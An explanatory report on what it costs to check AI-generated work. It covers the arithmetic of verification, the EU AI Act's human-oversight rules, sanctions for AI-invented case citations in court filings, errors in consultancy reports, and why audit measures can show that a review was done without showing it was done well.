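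In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed an interface that shows a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent has made. The interface helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

### When checking costs more than writing

Suppose an AI system writes a report with 40 claims, and each takes six minutes to check. Checking them all takes four hours. Requesting the report takes another ten minutes, and fixing four false claims at 15 minutes each takes an hour, for a total of five hours and ten minutes. A person who could write an equally accurate report in five hours would finish sooner by writing it unaided. A writer who takes each figure straight from its source has already done much of the checking. Someone new to the subject, who would need two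 days, still saves a lot of time with the AI draft.

Checking only some of the claims takes less time but can miss every error. If four of the 40 are false, a random sample of ten will include none of them 30% of the time. A full check can also miss errors. With r = 0.6, it finds 2.4 of the four on average and takes 100 minutes per error found. A second, independent check of the same quality would find about one more, at 250 minutes per error found.

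Ignoring the time needed for a fix, checking a claim is worthwhile if

chance that it is false × r × cost of a missed error > cost of the check

If a claim has a 10% chance of being false, a six-minute check that catches 60% of false claims (r = 0.6) saves time on average when a missed error would waste more than 100 minutes. At a 1% chance, the error would have to waste more than 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours. So a reviewer with limited time should begin with the claims that would do the most damage if they were false.

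*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) concludes from a more detailed model of this kind that as an AI system improves, a worwho correctly judges how much checking is worthwhile will check less, and the share of errors that get through will stay the same. Quality improves only when errors become so rare that checking is not worth doing at all. This result depends on assumptions about how people search for errors, and no study of human reviewers has confirmed it, but it would explain how better models could speed up work without making the finished product more accurate.

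People need to know that the error rate is low enough before they can skip the checks. In Lijo's main example, the rate must be below 0.85%, which takes 352 clean drafts in a row to establish. Underestimating the rate can let errors through. Lijo had Claude Sonnet 5.5 review financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. It caught every error when told the true rate, but when told that the rate was 3%, it usually checked nothing, and 22.5% of all the briefs went out with a wrong figure. The reviewer was a model acting on costs stated in its instructions, so the result doesn't show how people would behave.

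Review time also limits how much AI can speed up work. Lijo uses figures from GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, where experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review one. GPT-5 produced a draft in about 4.5 minutes. If an expert reviews every draft, the work can go at most 3.6 times as fast, even if no draft needs fixing. If the expert has to redo the 61% of drafts that weren't rated better than an expert's work, the work goes 1.1 times as fast.

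AI-drafted replies to patients can save clinicians time or add to their work. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that drafts saved clinicians about 20 seconds per reply. But *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that staff at a New York health system used only 19.4% of the drafts. The AI also drafted responses to the 80% of messages that got no reply, which added to the reviewing. Tim Burdick, a physician quoted in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), thinks a doctor who has to change 75% of a draft may be better off starting from scratch. He guesses that the share has to fall below 30% before drafts bring a substantial benefit. The Dartmouth team has not yet measured how long the editing takes.

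## Laws, professional duties and workplace rules that require checking

Checking takes time, and the person who skips it often isn't the one harmed by the errors they miss. Laws, professional duties and workplace rules are meant to make people check anyway. Court filings are the best public record of how well such requirements work, because lawyers must verify the cases they cite and judges often publish what happened when they didn't.

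### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the system must enable these people to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias.

The strictest rule covers systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

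Article 14 doesn't apply yet, unlike the rules on labelling AI content. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), lawmakers moved the start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, though not every system in those areas counts as high-risk. The date is 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. An assistant that answers a resident's question about a speed limit is unlikely to count as high-risk.

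Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) that the causes of automation bias don't match the way the Act divides responsibility between a system's provider and the organisation that uses it. A provider can add warnings, but the employer decides how many cases a reviewer must handle per hour.

Awareness is also a weak safeguard, since wrong advice misled even the trained physicians in the Pakistani trial. A company could warn its reviewers about automation bias without making them better at catching errors, though it might then fail the article's broader requirement for effective oversight.

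### Invented cases in court filings

Citing a court case that doesn't exist should be one of the easiest AI errors to prevent, because a lawyer can look up a case in minutes and the official record is unaffected by the model's errors. Rule 11 of the US federal courts, which is much older than ChatGPT, already requires checking. A lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that existing law supports its legal arguments.

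In June 2023, a New York court imposed a $5,000 penalty in *Mata v. Avianca*, one of the first cases involving fictitious AI output in court filings. Rodriguez (2026), of Brooklyn Law School, describes an "alarming rise" in lawyers' use of such output in federal courts since then. Damien Charlotin's public database of AI hallucination cases grew from 149 to 690 between June and December 2025, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). It held 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

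These are mostly decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, warns that the database doesn't track every fake citation. It can't include the ones nobody noticed, and people do miss them. In *Nuvola v. Wright* (2025), the opposing lawyer had not addressed the invented cases, and the court found them through its own research.

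Most of the people caught in the US were representing themselves. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 US entries on 12 October 2026, of which 885 involved self-represented people and 587 involved lawyers. The lawyers' entries rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

### The reasons lawyers gave

Some lawyers pointed to personal trouble or lack of time. One told a Kansas court that caring for his terminally ill mother and aunt had distracted him, according to Supreme Today's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 11 Sanctions for Generative AI Misuse*. In Delaware, a local lawyer said he had received a brief at the last minute. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that he still took responsibility and that the judge fined only his two colleagues, $3,000 each.

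Others may not have thought they were using AI. A senior British prosecutor cited an invented case that apparently came from an AI answer in a web search, according to a Guardian report quoted in the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026). Two judges called the explanation for the error "unsatisfactory".

The best-documented excuse comes from *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware. The plaintiffs' lawyer had used an AI tool to revise a brief, and the other side found invented quotations and legal claims in it. The lawyer attributed the oversight to a paralegal's review and filed a correction the next day. In the judge's order, *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, Will (2026) notes that the correction deleted quotation marks but kept the false descriptions. The correction still cited a real case, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil*, for a principle that doesn't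 appear in that case.

Looking up *Perconti* would show only that it exists, so somebody had to read it. Will held that a lawyer can't delegate this duty to a paralegal, "much less" to an AI program.

The lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. Brinsa reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the firm's policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and that more than 200 employees had completed its AI ethics training. He had passed the citations to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, then filed the brief without checking them himself. Will ordered him to pay $2,500 but spared the firm because of its policy and training, even though neither had led anyone to correct the brief before he filed it.

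### Whether penalties change behaviour

Penalties vary a lot. Vaquill found a monetary figure in 158 of the 587 lawyer entries, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of $110,204. Some of these sums are the other side's legal fees rather than fines. The database records a professional sanction in 116 entries. Choe-Groves (2026), a federal judge, gave a lawyer only a warning. Another judge ordered a lawyer to take a course and create "clear procedures" at her firm, as Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026) reports. Ohio's Supreme Court went further and indefinitely suspended a lawyer in November 2026 for dishonesty about four invented cases and for other violations, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026).

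A fine of $3,000 may be too small to make checking pay. Suppose a brief has 20 citations and each takes six minutes to check, which costs $600 at $300 an hour. If an unchecked brief has a 10% chance of containing an invented case, and a court catches and fines half of these, the expected fine is

0.10 × 0.50 × $3,000 = $150

The fine alone wouldn't persuade a lawyer who thought this way, though the risk of suspension or of losing clients might. Courts also often reduce penalties for lawyers who promptly admit the error, which encourages honesty once someone has found it but does little to encourage checking beforehand.

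The rise after *Mata* doesn't prove that sanctions have no effect, because far more lawyers were using AI by 2025 and more people were looking for fake citations. Without sanctions, the rise might have been steeper.

More recently, the number of cases has fallen. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth, which would end at about 200 at that pace. But the recent counts may be too low, because the database probably still gains older cases. It had 2,184 cases on 10 October and gained 150 by 23 November, more than the 117 from the fourth quarter.

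Charlotin credits the fall largely to better AI models and tools. That is plausible for tools that look up cases, although in the experiment described earlier GPT-5.1 invented a larger share of its case citations than the 2024 version of GPT-4o. Specialist legal tools with retrieval also had error rates of 17% to 33% in a 2025 study cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*. Sanctions and publicity may have contributed too, and these counts can't separate the causes. A better test would count the invented cases in random samples of filings from courts with and without a strict rule, before and after the rule began.

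Some courts have added rules specifically for AI. The UNC Law Library describes one state's new requirement that filers verify in their filings that the legal authorities they cite exist and are accurately cited. A filer can sign such a statement without doing the checking. In *Wilson v. Kipp Texas* (2025), a filer had used generative AI without disclosing it, and so had falsely certified that he hadn't used it.

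### Consultancy reports

Consultants face less formal rules, but a client can ask for its money back. In October 2025, Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report to the Australian government. The report contained references to works that don't exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, spotted the errors after the government published the report, so checks at both Deloitte and the government department had failed. Deloitte corrected the report and disclosed that it had used a language model.

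The refund got worldwide press coverage, but eight months later Hale (2026) reported in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full* that a KPMG report about AI contained AI hallucinations. Two cases are too few to tell whether consultancies as a whole have become more careful.

### Making review visible

A signature shows who is responsible for a check but not whether they did it. Employers and regulators can record more, but a determined or merely busy reviewer can satisfy each of these measures without checking anything:

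| Measure | What it records | How to meet it on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Named sign-off | Who answers for the result | Sign without reading |
| Log of opened sources | Which documents somebody opened | Open each one and close it |
| Override rate | How often the reviewer rejects the AI's output | Reject a few cases at random |
| Review speed | Time spent on each case | Leave the file open and do something else |
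| Written reasons | Why the reviewer agreed or disagreed | Reuse a stock paragraph or have a model write one |
| Random re-check | Whether a second reviewer agrees | Confirm the first verdict without redoing the work |

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) recommends several of these remedies for US government agencies, which reported more than 3,600 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory. Caputo would use random audits to look for officials who agree with the AI too often, or who approve its recommendations faster than they could check them. An official who never overrides the system, or seems to do so at random, would also raise suspicion. For the highest-stakes decisions, officials would have to write out their reasons.

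Speed is the easiest of these to interpret, but it can only show that files weren't read. Someone who approves forty 20-page files in an hour has spent an average of 90 seconds on each and can't have read them all, but spending half an hour on each wouldn't prove that they had.

Override rates mean little unless the employer knows how often the system is wrong. If it is wrong in 2% of cases, even a perfect reviewer has a 13% chance of finding nothing to override in 100 cases, but only about a 0.2% chance in 300. A useless review can also produce a normal-looking rate. Suppose the system is wrong in 50 cases out of 1,000 and an official rejects 50 at random. The official's override rate matches a perfect reviewer's, but on average the official catches only two or three of the errors and overturns about 47 correct recommendations.

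To tell these officials apart, an employer has to know which recommendations were wrong, either by planting errors or by having a second person review the decisions. Random re-checks are therefore the most informative measure in the table, as long as the second reviewer goes back to the sources and doesn't see the first verdict. Re-checking one decision in twenty adds only about 5% to the reviewing work, and the first reviewer can't tell which decisions the employer will pick.

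Logs are more useful for working out what went wrong. In *Leiske*, Will ordered the lawyer to provide a timeline of how he had used the AI tool, the instructions he had given the paralegal, and the databases used for verification, and to say whether any lawyer had checked the cited text. The lawyer had to reconstruct this about six months later, and a log from January would have been better evidence than his memory.

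### Accountability as display

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argued in *Seeing without knowing* (2018) that people who can see inside an algorithmic system can't necessarily understand it or hold anyone to account for it. A similar criticism applies to rules on human review, which can produce signatures, logs and training certificates that reassure outsiders while errors get through.

Caputo similarly complains that in US administrative law, overseers often check whether an agency took the required steps but not whether those steps led to good results. The paperwork can also become very burdensome. In Caputo's example, an agency took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page preamble to change one number in an air quality standard.

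The charge fits the safeguards in *Leiske* well, because the policy and training counted in the firm's favour although neither had stopped the error. It also fits Article 14's wording on awareness, unless regulators interpret "effectively" strictly enough to ask how many errors overseers catch. Johannes Walter, a researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, complains that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea".

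But a signature lets a court order a particular person to pay, and that person can't shift the blame to a paralegal or a chatbot. Knowing this probably makes some lawyers read the cases they cite. Nobody would hear about those lawyers, since their filings don't end up in Charlotin's database.

Caputo proposes that courts presume the technical parts of an AI-assisted decision are reasonable if the agency has tested the system's performance, monitored it and obtained independent verification. This would be better than treating an agency leniently because it has a policy, since a performance test can reveal errors that a policy document can't. It is uncertain whether the scheme would remain affordable. Caputo accepts that it will just be another layer of procedure if the cost of audits grows in step with the complexity of AI systems.

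### Who bears the error and who pays for the check

A lawyer who skips the check saves time, but other people bear much of the cost. Suppose an invented case wastes $10,000 of other people's work. At the 10% risk in the example above, an unchecked brief costs them $1,000 on average. Checking it would cost $600, so the check is worthwhile overall, even though it would cost more than the lawyer's expected fine of $150.

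These errors can harm people who had little to do with them. In a claim for unpaid overtime against the clothing company Vuori, the employee's own lawyers filed a motion with one nonexistent case and eight quotations that weren't in the case they cited. Duane Morris' *AI Hallucinated Case Citations Prompt Sanctions And Delay Class Action Settlement* (2026) reports that this delayed the settlement.

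Courts can make the people responsible for false citations cover some of the cost of checking them by ordering them to pay the other side's fees. A New York judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. Unlike a fine paid to the court, this rewards opponents for checking. But the person who failed to check isn't always the only one who has to pay. In the Ader case, described in American Inns of Court's *Ethical Pitfalls in the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, the court made both the clients and their lawyers compensate the other side.

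Workplaces have the same problem when one department gains from faster work and another handles the complaints. If a manager sets a target of forty files an hour for a reviewer to sign off, a rule that punishes only the reviewer for errors leaves the target in place. Charging the department that sets the target for those errors would give its manager a reason to allow more time.

The resident who asks about the speed limit has no opponent to catch the mistake and no court to award costs. Unless the council or a local newspaper checks the answer and publishes a correction, the resident has to spend time checking it or accept the consequences of any error.
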